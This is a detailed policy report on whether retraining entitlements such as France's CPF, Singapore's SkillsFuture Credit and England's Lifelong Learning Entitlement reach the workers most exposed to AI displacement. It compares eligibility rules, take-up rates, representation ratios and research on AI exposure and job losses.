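# Do retraining entitlements reach the workers most exposed to AI displacement?

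## How retraining entitlements work

A retraining entitlement gives adults a right to public money or training time that they can use for courses. France has had one in some form since 2004, Singapore introduced one for its citizens in 2015, and several other European countries are trying out their own. In *Advancing Adult Skills through Individual Learning Accounts*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, gives the automation of jobs by artificial intelligence (AI) and robots as one reason for such schemes. In principle, workers in a shrinking occupation can use the entitlement to train for another one, before or after losing their job.

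### What counts as an entitlement

Most recent schemes are individual learning accounts, which hold a worker's training entitlement and stay with the worker across jobs. In June 2022 the Council of the European Union recommended that its member states adopt such accounts and give holders "full ownership of the entitlements, irrespective of the funding source". The accounts contain no cash. The state spends money only when a holder buys a course, so spending can be far lower than the total value of the entitlements. In early 2025 the Caisse des Dépôts (2025), the public financial institution that runs the French scheme, counted 37.6 million private-sector accounts with an average balance of 2,390 euros, or about 90 billion euros in total. Actual spending is around 2 billion euros a year. France can afford these entitlements because most holders leave most of their credit unused.

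A training voucher is a one-off subsidy that a person can spend with an approved provider, and getting one often requires official approval. Germany's Bildungsgutschein, for example, is a voucher for people who are out of work or at risk of it, who must first consult the Federal Employment Agency and get its approval. The distinction between vouchers and individual learning accounts is not always clear. The OECD regards the current Croatian, Czech and Lithuanian schemes as closer to vouchers, and Broecke (2023), in *Individual Learning Accounts*, counted the French scheme as the only real individual learning account to date.

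Other public training money carries no guarantee, because the budget can run out before everyone eligible has received help. The main US law in this area, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), pays for job search help and training out of capped funds. Its "individual training accounts" are effectively vouchers, and the OECD lists state agencies and local workforce boards as the bodies in charge of them. The Dutch scheme STAP, which ran in 2022 and 2023, had features of both an entitlement and a capped fund. Nearly every adult below pension age could apply for up to 1,000 euros a year, but the government opened the scheme in rounds, and applicants typically used up each round's money almost at once. It reached 214,500 people in 2022. Ministers cut the budget twice in 2023 and set aside nothing for 2024, three years before the scheme was due to end. Workers planning a change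 of occupation cannot rely much on a right that depends on a yearly budget decision.

With employer-paid training, the firm picks the course, usually for its own needs, and workers lose access when the job ends. Under France's retraining entitlement, employers still supply most of the money, through a levy of 1% of payroll (0.55% for firms with fewer than 11 employees), but they have no say over how a worker spends the training credit.

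Finally, England's new Lifelong Learning Entitlement (LLE) is unusual among retraining entitlements because it is a right to borrow for tuition. Borrowers repay 9% of their earnings above £25,000 a year. The state cancels any balance left after 40 years, and its contribution is the amount it writes off.

### From credit to course in France

France's retraining account is the compte personnel de formation (CPF). *La régulation du compte personnel de formation* (Capus, 2026), a report for the French Senate's finance committee, describes how it worked before a 2018 reform. Workers held their credit in hours and had to go through their employer or a training fund run jointly by employers and unions. They could take only courses on a national, regional or industry list. Workers could not take courses on another industry's list, so the scheme was especially bad for people who wanted to change fields.

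The 2018 law converted the hours into euros, abolished the lists and let people buy courses directly on a website and app, Mon Compte Formation. Accepted applications rose from about 500,000 in 2018 to 1.49 million in 2024. Almost everyone Capus interviewed, including critics, attributed much of that growth to the app.

Suppose an accounts clerk works full-time for a private firm and has a vocational diploma. Each year of work adds 500 euros to the clerk's account, up to a ceiling of 5,000, so after five years the clerk has 2,500 euros. A worker without a basic vocational certificate, or with a disability, gets 800 euros a year, up to a ceiling of 8,000. Anyone working at least half-time receives the full annual amount, and people who work less receive a proportion of it.

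The clerk logs in with a secure digital identity, checks the balance and searches the catalogue by occupation, subject, place, format or price. The catalogue held 185,517 different courses at the end of 2025. The clerk picks a session and asks to enrol, and the provider replies with a quote, which they can revise together. When the clerk accepts, the app calculates how much the account covers. The clerk pays any remainder by card or asks for a top-up, for instance from the employer, the region or France Travail, the public employment service. The Caisse des Dépôts then pays the provider.

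No adviser or official has to approve the course. The employer has to agree only if the course takes place during working hours, according to Centre Inffo's *Tableau comparatif du CPF selon le statut du titulaire du compte* (2026). The account pays for courses but doesn't provide paid time off, so a clerk whose employer refuses has to study in the evenings or at weekends.

Since April 2026, people in work have had to pay a fixed 150 euros towards each course, up from 100 euros when the government introduced this co-payment in 2024. Jobseekers are exempt, as are people whose employer pays for the training, as Service Public's *CPF* (2026) explains. If the clerk chooses a 1,200-euro course, the account pays 1,050 euros and 1,450 remain. For a 4,000-euro course, 1,500 euros would have to come from another source.

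New ceilings also push people towards longer courses. Service Public's *What changes in 2026 for the use of CPF?* (2026) lists ceilings of 1,500 euros for most short certificates, such as English tests, 1,600 for a skills assessment and 900 for preparation for a car or motorcycle licence. Courses for qualifications on the main national register, which often last from six months to several years, have no such ceiling. The average account balance would cover only a small part of the price of many of them.

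If the clerk loses the job, they keep the balance and no longer owe the co-payment, but they stop receiving the yearly credits, which go only to people in work. They may then need a top-up to take a long course. The OECD reports that France Travail added money to about 15% of the 2.2 million applications accepted from jobseekers since 2015, around 1,700 euros on average.

### The main schemes compared

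| Scheme | Who is eligible | How much | Who approves courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPF (France) | Residents from 16 to retirement; only people in work earn new credit | €500 a year up to €5,000; €800 up to €8,000 for low-qualified or disabled workers | A national agency, through two registers of certificates; the law adds a few other types |
| SkillsFuture Credit (Singapore) | Citizens aged 25 and over | S$500 at 25 and S$4,000 at 40 | Public agencies, mainly through a national list of skills by occupation |
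| Individual training accounts (US) | Adults and displaced workers whom local offices select, while funds last | No national amount; local boards set limits | States, through lists of eligible providers |
| Lifelong Learning Entitlement (England) | Adults up to 60, with less for those who have already had student funding | Tuition loan of up to £39,160, plus possible living-cost loans | The government, for courses at registered providers |
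| Accounts in the 2022 EU recommendation | Every working-age adult | An "adequate" yearly sum, with no figure | Each member state, through a national registry |

The value of a training credit varies by country. Singapore already subsidises up to 90% of the fee for courses that match its skills list, and the credit pays towards the rest, so S$4,000 (about 2,800 euros) buys more training there than it would at full price. The EU also recommends career guidance and paid training leave, which money in an account cannot replace, but its recommendation is not binding. By 2024, 14 of the 27 member states were planning, piloting or running a scheme.

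The Student Loans Company opened applications for England's Lifelong Learning Entitlement (LLE) loan on 30 October 2026, for courses that begin from 1 January 2027 (*Applications for the Lifelong Learning Entitlement (LLE) are now open*, 2026). It had delayed the opening by a month for more testing, according to Mellor's *LLE applications delayed again for ‘testing’* (2026). Adults can now borrow for single modules for the first time. A module or bundle of modules must make up at least a quarter of a full-time year and belong to an existing full qualification, according to the Department for Education's *Lifelong learning entitlement* (2025). Modules taken from degrees must also be in a priority subject such as computing, engineering or nursing.

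The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) calculates that someone who already has a three-year degree will generally have about one year of loan left. That is little support for a graduate who has to start again in another field, though the government allows extra borrowing for some full courses, including nursing, teacher training and social work. Early demand also looks weak. The department expected more than 2,000 enrolments in a 2022–23 trial of short courses but got 125, and Times Higher Education's *Universities ‘poorly prepared’ for Lifelong Learning Entitlement* (2026) reported in November that take-up at the launch would probably be low.

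Since 1 July 2026, the United States has also offered Pell Grants, its federal grants for students from low-income families, for some short job training under the name Workforce Pell. Nadworny (2026) reported in *'Workforce Pell' kicks off, but colleges find that few programs qualify* that only 12 states had set out how colleges could apply when the scheme opened, and that colleges were finding that few of their programmes qualified. At the end of August, colleges around the country were still seeking approval, according to ABC News' *As Pell grants expand, students see openings to afford short-term job training* (2026). For now, what a worker can get depends heavily on the state and the college.

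### The training gap behind the schemes

Governments first took an interest in learning accounts in the 1990s, when, according to Broecke, they hoped to create a market in training. People would choose their own training, and providers would have to improve to attract them. Current interest has more to do with workers who don't get training from an employer. Firms recoup the cost of a course only while the trainee stays, so they have less reason to train temporary workers or people who work only a few hours a week. The self-employed have no employer to pay for their training.

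Workers in non-standard jobs got less training, according to charts in All Digital's *Individual Learning Accounts* (2020), which use data from 2012 and 2015 to compare low-skilled, part-time, temporary and self-employed workers with high-skilled and full-time permanent ones. In the German part of the Adult Education Survey, participation is also low among low-skilled and older adults, migrants, carers and people in atypical jobs. In response, the German government plans accounts for people on low incomes, according to the OECD's *Support for developing Individual Learning Accounts in Germany*.

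University-level study is rare among adults. The IFS uses part-time entrants as a rough indicator, since most are older people returning to education, and in 2024–25 they made up 0.3% of the UK's working-age population. The EU aims for 60% of adults to take part in some training every year by 2030.

Public money for training can widen gaps in who gets trained as well as narrow them. The Dutch government introduced STAP to replace a tax deduction for training costs that had mostly helped high earners. Lithuania, by contrast, limits its account to people who have a job and at least a vocational qualification, because the employment service already pays for others. This excludes unemployed people and people without a vocational qualification, two groups that other governments meant to reach. Who actually uses the schemes also varies by country.

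### Five steps that multiply

A retraining entitlement helps a worker at risk of losing their job to AI only if five conditions hold. The worker must be eligible and must use the entitlement. The training must be additional, meaning it would not have happened without the subsidy. The course must be good, which fraud and poor providers can prevent. And the worker must end up in better or safer work than they would have had otherwise.

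Only a share of the people who pass each step also pass the next, so the shares multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of 1,000 exposed workers are eligible, which leaves 800. If one in ten of those uses the entitlement (the take-up rate), 80 remain. Half of the 80 would have trained anyway at their own or their employer's expense, a share economists call deadweight, which leaves 40. If 60% of the 40 get a good course, 24 remain, and if 40% of those move into better or safer work because of it, the scheme has helped about 10 of the original 1,000, even though no single share is extremely low. Extending eligibility to everybody would raise the result from 10 to 12, while doubling take-up would raise it to 19.

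The steps affect one another. A more generous subsidy may raise take-up mainly by attracting people who would have paid for the course themselves, in which case the third share falls as the second rises. Multiplying the shares also gives an exact result only if researchers measure each share among the people who reached that step. Evidence on take-up may come from one country and evidence on earnings from another, so a product of published figures is a rough guide to size.

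The evidence on the last steps comes mainly from two types of study. A randomised trial offers a programme by lottery and follows both the people who won an offer and those who did not. Because only chance separates the groups at the start, researchers can attribute later differences in work or pay to the offer, though chance can still produce differences in small samples. A matched comparison compares trainees with people who did not train but are similar in age, occupation, past earnings and other recorded traits. Its weakness is that the trainees may also have been more motivated, or more worried about their jobs, which records do not capture.

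The average result of a trial that offers vouchers by lottery already includes people who won an offer and never enrolled, so multiplying it by a take-up rate would count non-use twice. Schemes can also use lotteries because they are short of money. The Dutch STAP subsidy allocated its places at random among applicants, so those who missed out can serve as a comparison group. France's scheme, the largest in Europe, credits an account for everybody in work, so it has no such group and is one of the harder schemes to evaluate.

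## Which workers AI exposes, and which could least absorb a job loss

Economists measure workers' exposure to AI with scores that estimate how much of an occupation's work AI can do or already does. A high score does not mean the job will disappear. Many of the highest-scoring occupations are well-paid professions, whose members would usually cope better with losing a job than the office clerks and secretaries who score about as high.

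### How exposure scores work

Most exposure scores start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks about 800 occupations down into tasks. In a 2023 study led by OpenAI, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues assessed whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time each task takes without making the result worse. A task scored 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. People and GPT-4 both rated the tasks, and each occupation's score combines its task ratings. The study found that about 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% have at least half, results that *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes as the most widely cited in the field.

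Those ratings cover what AI could do in principle. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined them with records of what people do with Claude, the model made by their employer, Anthropic. Their measure, called observed exposure, counts a task only if a language model could speed it up and the records show enough use of Claude for it at work. Tasks that users hand over completely get full weight, and tasks they do with Claude's help get half. The measure then weights each task by its share of the time spent on the job. For example, an office worker's week might be 40% data entry that the firm has fully automated, 30% letters that the worker drafts with Claude's help, and 30% meeting visitors. The job's observed exposure would be 40% plus half of 30%, or 55%.

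Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers score 67%. About 30% of workers score zero, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics. Actual use is far behind what is possible. Language models could speed up 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematics jobs, but Claude covered 33%. The records come from one company's customers, who use Claude heavily for coding, so programmers may rank higher than they would in data from all AI products. Still, for every additional 10 points of observed exposure, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 percentage points less job growth between 2024 and 2034. Its projections have no such relationship with the theoretical scores alone.

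Neither kind of score shows whether AI replaces workers or helps them. If AI halves the time an accountant needs for a set of accounts, the firm might take on twice as many clients or keep half as many accountants. The outcome depends largely on how much more work customers want when the price falls. Economists have made similar misjudgments before. Massenkoff and McCrory point out that a well-known study classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but a decade later employment in most of those jobs was still growing at a healthy rate.

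The scores also depend on which AI model does the rating. Lund and colleagues report that Yin and colleagues put the 2023 questions to three newer models (ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5) and got average exposure figures that differed by a factor of 3.6. Frank and colleagues compared a decade of scores and found that they agree only weakly and sometimes contradict one another. Any single count of "exposed workers" is therefore rough. The newer models disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that mix thinking with physical work, but their ratings were stable for purely linguistic work. A lot of clerical work is close to purely linguistic, which is a reason to trust its high scores.

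O*NET describes American jobs, while many of the entitlements are in Europe, but the exposure scores do seem to carry over to some extent. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) found, using a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, that an occupation's exposure score strongly predicted whether its workers used generative AI.

### Exposed workers are often well paid

Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of US workers with the 30% who have no exposure, using survey data from just before ChatGPT's release. The exposed group earned 47% more on average. Its share of women was 16 percentage points higher, and 17.4% of its workers had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed.

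Exposed workers and disadvantaged workers are therefore different groups, which complicates any judgement of who benefits from retraining entitlements. If graduates use a scheme most, it looks unfair by the usual standard but may be reaching many exposed workers. Reaching low-paid cleaners and cooks may be worthwhile for other reasons, but it does little about AI exposure.

Forecasts of job losses differ from exposure scores. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that more than 70% of jobs in declining US occupations could be in the bottom two fifths of the wage scale, mainly in office support, retail and transport. The estimate includes other kinds of automation and wider economic trends, so truck drivers and cashiers matter more in it than in exposure scores for language models, though office support ranks high on both.

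### Who could least absorb a job loss

How well people recover from a layoff depends on much more than their occupation's exposure. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, built an index of adaptive capacity, meaning a worker's means of absorbing a job loss. It covers 356 occupations and 95.9% of the US workforce, and has four components:

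- Savings are the median worker's wealth without home, business or vehicles, minus unsecured debt. People with savings can search for longer instead of taking the first offer, although studies find little effect on the pay of the next job.
- Skill transferability is how closely an occupation's skills and activities resemble those of all other occupations. Large and growing occupations count for more in this average.
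- Local job density is the number of workers per square mile in the areas where people in the occupation work. Displaced workers in sparsely populated places tend to lose more earnings.
- Age enters as the share of workers who are 55 or older, which lowers the score. In one US study, people aged 55 to 64 who had lost a job were 16 percentage points less likely to find another than those aged 35 to 44.

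Manning and Aguirre put the four components on a common scale (z, the distance from the average occupation) and gave them equal weight:

average = (z savings + z transferability + z density − z age) / 4

They then ranked the occupations by this average. An occupation with a score of 14 has more adaptive capacity than 14% of the workforce.

Exposure and adaptive capacity tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.50. Savings correlate most strongly with exposure (0.59), and skill transferability much less (0.23). Exposed workers therefore tend to have more capacity mainly because they have more savings, and only slightly because their skills are useful elsewhere. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity, while 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the whole workforce, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity. The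 table gives some of Manning and Aguirre's scores for highly exposed occupations.

| Occupation | Exposure score (%) | Adaptive capacity (0–100) | US workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General secretaries and administrative assistants | 59 | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62 | 23 | 831,000 |
| Insurance sales agents | 53 | 24 | 469,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82 | 29 | 53,000 |
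| Receptionists and information clerks | 58 | 30 | 965,000 |
| Web developers | 64 | 97 | 79,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50 | 99 | 341,000 |
| Computer and information systems managers | 56 | 99 | 646,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60 | 100 | 385,000 |

General office clerks and the two groups of secretaries make up about 5 million of the 6.1 million workers. Women hold 86% of the 6.1 million jobs, according to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). These workers are spread across the country, making up between 3.1% and 5.2% of the workforce in 90% of US urban areas, with the highest shares in college towns and state capitals. Regional aid for a few hard-hit places would miss most of them.

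Customer service representatives are a less clear case. Their occupational group, office and administrative support, has the highest average exposure of any major group and a low average capacity (36 out of 100), but they are not among the 15 highly exposed occupations with the lowest capacity.

The index scores occupations, so a secretary with large savings gets the same score as one in debt. It also relies on what happened to people who lost their jobs in ordinary times. If AI cut jobs in many similar occupations at once, skills that transfer between them would help much less, and the index could overstate how secure professionals are. A high share of older workers lowers the score, so an occupation full of 23-year-olds looks more adaptable, yet people who start their careers in a bad job market can earn less for years.

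### What has happened to jobs so far

The best-known evidence on AI and employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US workers each month. It found no widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% across all occupations.

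Among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation a year earlier gave 15%. In 2025 Brynjolfsson and colleagues headlined 13%, from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm. Comparisons of 13% with 19%, such as the one in the education newsletter Work Shift, mix two methods and exaggerate how fast the gap has grown.

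Employers created this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, much like those in other occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but did not follow that pattern where users mostly ask it for help.

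Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused this gap. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation shrinks it to 9 points. This could mean that something else is hurting graduate jobs, or that AI is affecting them because they rely on the kind of formal knowledge that language models have learned. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also followed different trends before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's payroll records. Axios' *The career ladder's disappearing rung* (2026) reported on two papers that point to remote work instead. In the payroll data, adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only to 15 points, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole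 explanation.

Massenkoff and McCrory used the US government's monthly household survey and found no clear rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, although their method could detect only differences of about one percentage point or more. They did find that 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in the most exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, a result that is barely statistically significant. Unemployment figures can miss this kind of harm because the survey classifies unemployed people by their previous job, and many young people have never had one. Some also give up looking or go back to college, so they may not be counted as unemployed.

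Several other studies find little or no effect. Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab tracked the mix of occupations in the United States up to 2025 and found nothing remarkable. Henseke reports that Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in earnings or hours in 11 exposed Danish occupations where chatbots had spread widely. Henseke's own study found no detectable effect on European workers' tasks. But his survey ran mostly in the first half of 2024, when 12% of the workers used generative AI in their jobs. By early 2026 the share in the United States was 43%, so the European results describe an early stage of adoption.

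Some studies have also found evidence of wider harm. Dominski and Lee, cited by Lund and colleagues, updated their exposure score as AI improved and found lower employment and higher unemployment in highly exposed US occupations by early 2025. Hyman and colleagues, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. These findings are exceptions for now, and the evidence for reduced hiring is stronger than the evidence for layoffs.

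The United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if employment had stayed on its 2005–19 path, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, an organisation working on the AI transition (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers conclude that most of the missing workers were never hired. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, which helps explain why the overall figures look healthy. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average.

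The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. Its size also depends on which years are used as the baseline. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, used growth from 2015 to 2019, years without a recession, and calculated a gap of about 3 million jobs.

### Three groups of workers

Retraining entitlements would have to work differently for exposed professionals, for exposed clerical and customer service workers, and for young people who cannot find entry-level work.

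Exposed professionals include programmers, financial analysts and marketing managers. Most have savings and a degree, and many could pay for a short course themselves. But moving to a new profession at similar pay may take years of study, far more than most entitlements cover. Some are also less adaptable than their pay suggests. Accountants and computer programmers have only moderate adaptive capacity compared with other highly exposed workers, because their skills are specialised or their workforce is older.

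Clerical and customer service workers face similar exposure, and the clerical workers, at least, have much less to fall back on. A secretary in their late fifties with few savings needs a course that leads quickly to a job nearby. A good entitlement could make the most difference for this group, if AI does replace their work.

Young people who cannot find entry-level work have no job loss for an employer or benefits office to record. Many are graduates, so they may not look like candidates for retraining. Training may also be the wrong remedy, because a course can do little about a shortage of jobs. Rachel Lipson, a former adviser to the Biden administration, argues in a paper described by Work Shift that governments need to know whether young people lack skills, have trouble finding the right employer, cost too much for what they can do, or face a real shortage of entry-level jobs.

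Some schemes start only after a layoff, such as the part of WIOA for displaced workers, meaning people who lost a job because their employer no longer needed the work done. These schemes can help professionals and clerical workers once they are out of work, but not young people who were never hired. They also don't help a secretary who keeps her job while her employer and others nearby stop filling vacancies. She has fewer jobs to move to each year, but she isn't eligible because she hasn't been laid off.

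Entitlements built on work history, like France's CPF, treat the three groups differently. A secretary and an accountant who have each worked full-time for ten years without taking a course both have the maximum balance, while a 23-year-old who has spent a year looking for a first job has little or nothing. Singapore's credit does not depend on work history, but a 23-year-old is too young to receive it. A 23-year-old can use England's loan, though recent graduates have usually spent most of it on their degree.

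## Who uses the entitlements

Critics often object that retraining entitlements mainly help people who already have degrees and good jobs. Evidence from adult education in general supports this objection. Across OECD countries, 70% of adults with high literacy skills take part in some form of learning, compared with 26% of adults with low literacy, according to the OECD's *To what extent do adults participate in education and training?* The OECD's *Who is missing out?* adds that learners tend to have better-educated parents. The OECD has concluded that the people who need training most, including workers in jobs at high risk of automation, get the least. Singh and Ehlers, in *Challenging the Matthew Effect Through Individual Learning Accounts?*, call this tendency the Matthew effect, after the Bible verse in which those who have plenty receive more.

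The evidence on entitlements themselves is more mixed. Graduates and managers use some schemes far more than other workers. But France's training account also reaches many jobseekers, and most people trained through WIOA in the United States have low incomes.

### Measuring take-up and representation

The take-up rate shows how much people use a scheme:

take-up rate = people who use the scheme in a period / people eligible in that period

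The representation ratio shows whether a group gets its share of the places:

representation ratio = group's share of users / group's share of eligible people

A ratio of 1 means that the group uses the scheme as much as the average eligible person. Below 1, the group is under-served.

*Gelingt es mit individuellen Lernprogrammen, die am stärksten benachteiligten Gruppen zu erreichen?*, the German edition of a chapter in the OECD's 2019 review of learning accounts, reports French data from 2015 to 2018. People with less than upper secondary education made up 42% of the labour force but took only 26% of the courses that employees financed through the CPF, France's individual training account. People with a tertiary qualification made up 38% of the labour force and took 56% of the courses. Relative to their shares of the labour force, graduates were about 2.4 times as likely to use the account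 as workers without upper secondary education.

The ratio also equals the group's take-up rate divided by the overall take-up rate. If u of a group's e eligible members use a scheme, and U of all E eligible people do, then (u/U) / (e/E) = (u/e) / (U/E). This helps when a scheme publishes only take-up rates by group.

Both measures depend on knowing who is eligible. Eligibility rules change and often involve income or past training, so researchers usually use the whole labour force as the comparison group instead. The ratio also doesn't reflect a scheme's size. A scheme in which every group had a ratio of 1 would be fair, but if only 0.2% of workers took part, it would make almost no difference.

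### Few eligible people use any scheme in a given year

At the end of 2025, 40.9 million people in France had credit in a training account, and the scheme accepted 1.34 million new applications that year, according to the Caisse des Dépôts' *Les chiffres-clés* (2025). These figures put annual take-up slightly below 3.3%, because some people apply more than once a year. Centre Inffo (2025) reports that 4.7 million people used the account between November 2019 and the end of 2023, equivalent to about one in nine of today's account holders.

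Use has also fallen from its peak. Insee, the French statistics office, counted almost 2 million course starts in 2021 and 1.39 million in 2024.

The table compares the CPF with other schemes. Most of the figures come from the OECD's *Participation in Individual Learning Schemes and outcomes*. Their denominators differ, so only large gaps between schemes are meaningful.

| Scheme | Period | Take-up | Measured against |
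|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsFuture Credit (Singapore) | 2018 | 5.8% | Citizens aged 25 and over |
| CPF (France) | 2025 | 3.3% | Accounts with credit (applications, not people) |
| learn$ave (Canadian pilot) | 2001–08 | About 3% | Eligible people on low incomes, over the whole pilot |
| CPF before the app (France) | Late 2010s | About 2% | Labour force |
| Bildungskonto (Upper Austria) | Late 2010s | About 2% | Labour force |
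| STAP (Netherlands) | 2022 | About 2% | Adults below pension age |
| Individual learning account (Scotland) | Late 2010s | Just under 1% | Labour force |
| Carta ILA (Tuscany) | 2009–14 | 0.2% | Labour force |
| Individual training accounts (US) | 2016 | 1.2% in Michigan, 0.6% in Washington State | Unemployed people |

Singapore's scheme had the highest take-up in the OECD's comparison, but take-up fell from 6.5% in 2017 to 5.8% in 2018. Both figures predate the S$4,000 credit for people over 40. In the United Kingdom, an early learning account also attracted many users, partly because of fraud and mis-selling, and the government closed it after 15 months.

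Take-up of a capped scheme mostly reflects its budget. The Dutch STAP subsidy reached 214,500 people in 2022, about 2% of the roughly 11 million adults who could apply, but each round's money ran out almost at once, so this figure measures how many places the government paid for, not demand. The rounds also favoured people who knew the opening date, had already chosen a course and could be online that day. A secretary who learned in June that her job was at risk might have had to wait for the next round, and there were none after 2023.

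Budgets also limited use in Upper Austria, where the number of users fell from 21,315 in 2009 to 14,558 in 2017. The region cut the scheme's funding by almost 40% between 2012 and 2018. In 2019 Scotland's skills agency capped its scheme at 15,000 places for the first time. US funding for training accounts rose during the financial crisis and then fell below its earlier level. These precedents are discouraging for a fast wave of job losses, when far more people would need training at once.

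### France reaches jobseekers, but managers are over-represented among workers

Capus concluded in July 2026 that the CPF is well targeted, noting that 79% of its 2025 users were not managers and 58% had a baccalauréat (the French school-leaving qualification) or less. These figures are broadly right, but they don't show that the scheme favours lower-level workers.

The 79% includes jobseekers. Capus gives their share as 43% in his text and 40.8% in a chart. The chart's figure fits better, because managers (20%), other employees (40%) and jobseekers (40.8%) then add up to about 100%. The categories therefore do not overlap, and somebody who managed a department until last month counts as a jobseeker and a non-manager.

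About two fifths of users have no job, so comparing managers' 20% share of users with their share of jobs would be misleading. Among users in work, managers make up 20 / (100 − 40.8), or 34%. The Caisse des Dépôts gives slightly different figures (21% managers and 43% jobseekers), which result in 37%. Managers and higher professionals hold a little over a fifth of French jobs, so their share of users in work is around 1.6 times their share of jobs, although account records and employment surveys may define managers slightly differently. The two shares would be equal only if managers held more than a third of all jobs.

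The overall share of managers among users has hardly changed, but the share of jobseekers has risen. In 2024 jobseekers made up 33.4% of users, so people in work accounted for about 990,000 of that year's 1.49 million accepted applications. In 2025 applications from people in work fell by a fifth, to about 790,000 of 1.34 million, while those from jobseekers rose from about 500,000 to 550,000. The co-payment for people in work began in May 2024, when the government also restricted the use of the account for driving licences.

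Use of the accounts appears to have held up better among managers than among other workers. In February 2025 the Caisse des Dépôts put managers at 20% of users and jobseekers at 37%, so managers made up 32% of users in work. By the same calculation, that share had risen to the 37% given above by the end of the year, although non-managers remained about 80% of all users.

Capus's reading is better supported for jobseekers. They make up a far larger share of users than of the workforce, and those who use the account are representative of unemployed people by education. In 2024, 42% of them had no baccalauréat, the same share as among all unemployed people (a representation ratio of 1.0), according to *Le compte personnel de formation* (2025), a report by France compétences, the agency that finances most of the scheme. In general adult education, the ratio for people with little schooling is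 far below 1.0.

Among users in work, the share without a baccalauréat fell from an average of 38% in 2021–23 to 32% in 2024. Unemployed people have less schooling on average than people in work, so fewer than 42% of workers lack a baccalauréat. The ratio of these workers' share of users to their share of the workforce in employment is therefore at least 32/42, or 0.76. They are probably under-served, but much less so than before the 2018 reform, when the ratio for the least educated was 0.62.

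The reform may explain part of that improvement. In 2016, when workers still held their credit in hours, 92% of the employees who used it went through their employer, according to the OECD. Employees in firms with fewer than 10 staff participated at a quarter of the rate of those in firms with 250 to 499, which are more likely to have a personnel department that promotes the scheme. Managers were 3.4 times as likely as manual workers to use the CPF, a wider gap than in job-related training in general, where they were 1.7 times as likely to take part in 2012. By 2024, however, France compétences reported that gaps by education were smaller in the CPF than in vocational training as a whole, though they were widening again.

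Many claims that learning accounts serve the advantaged, including those in the OECD's 2019 review, therefore rest partly on an older version of the French scheme. Removing the employer's role and the course lists seems to have brought in more workers with little education, though other changes over the same years, such as the addition of new courses, may also have contributed.

Published figures on users' education conflict. The Caisse des Dépôts reports that 60% of users have less than a baccalauréat, while France compétences, citing the employment ministry, reports that 64% of people who started a course in 2024 had a baccalauréat or more. The 60% figure probably includes people whose highest qualification is the baccalauréat, which would bring it close to Capus's 58%. About a third of users would then have no baccalauréat, about a fifth would have only that, and the rest would have some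 higher education. Capus puts the share with a master's degree or doctorate at 16%.

People aged 56 and over are also underrepresented, making up roughly 10% of users but holding considerably more than 10% of French jobs. Capus calls their share of users satisfactory because older people rarely train. Women's share of users fell below their share of the labour force in 2024 for the first time since 2020, mainly because many men used the account for motorcycle licences and security courses.

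### Eligibility rules change who takes part

Other countries' schemes show how much the profile of users depends on who may apply. The table gives representation ratios for the schemes with usable data, relative to the labour force unless otherwise noted.

| Scheme | Group | Share of users | Share of labour force | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPF, employees, 2015–18 | Tertiary education | 56% | 38% | 1.5 |
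| CPF, employees, 2015–18 | Less than upper secondary | 26% | 42% | 0.6 |
| CPF, jobseekers, 2024 | No baccalauréat | 42% | 42% (of unemployed people) | 1.0 |
| CPF, users in work, 2025 | Managers | 34–37% | A little over a fifth (of jobs) | About 1.6 |
| Cheque formação (Portugal), 2017 | Tertiary education | 32% | 23% | 1.4 |
| Bildungskonto (Upper Austria), about 2016 | Tertiary education | Take-up of 0.7% | Overall take-up of 1.6% | 0.4 |
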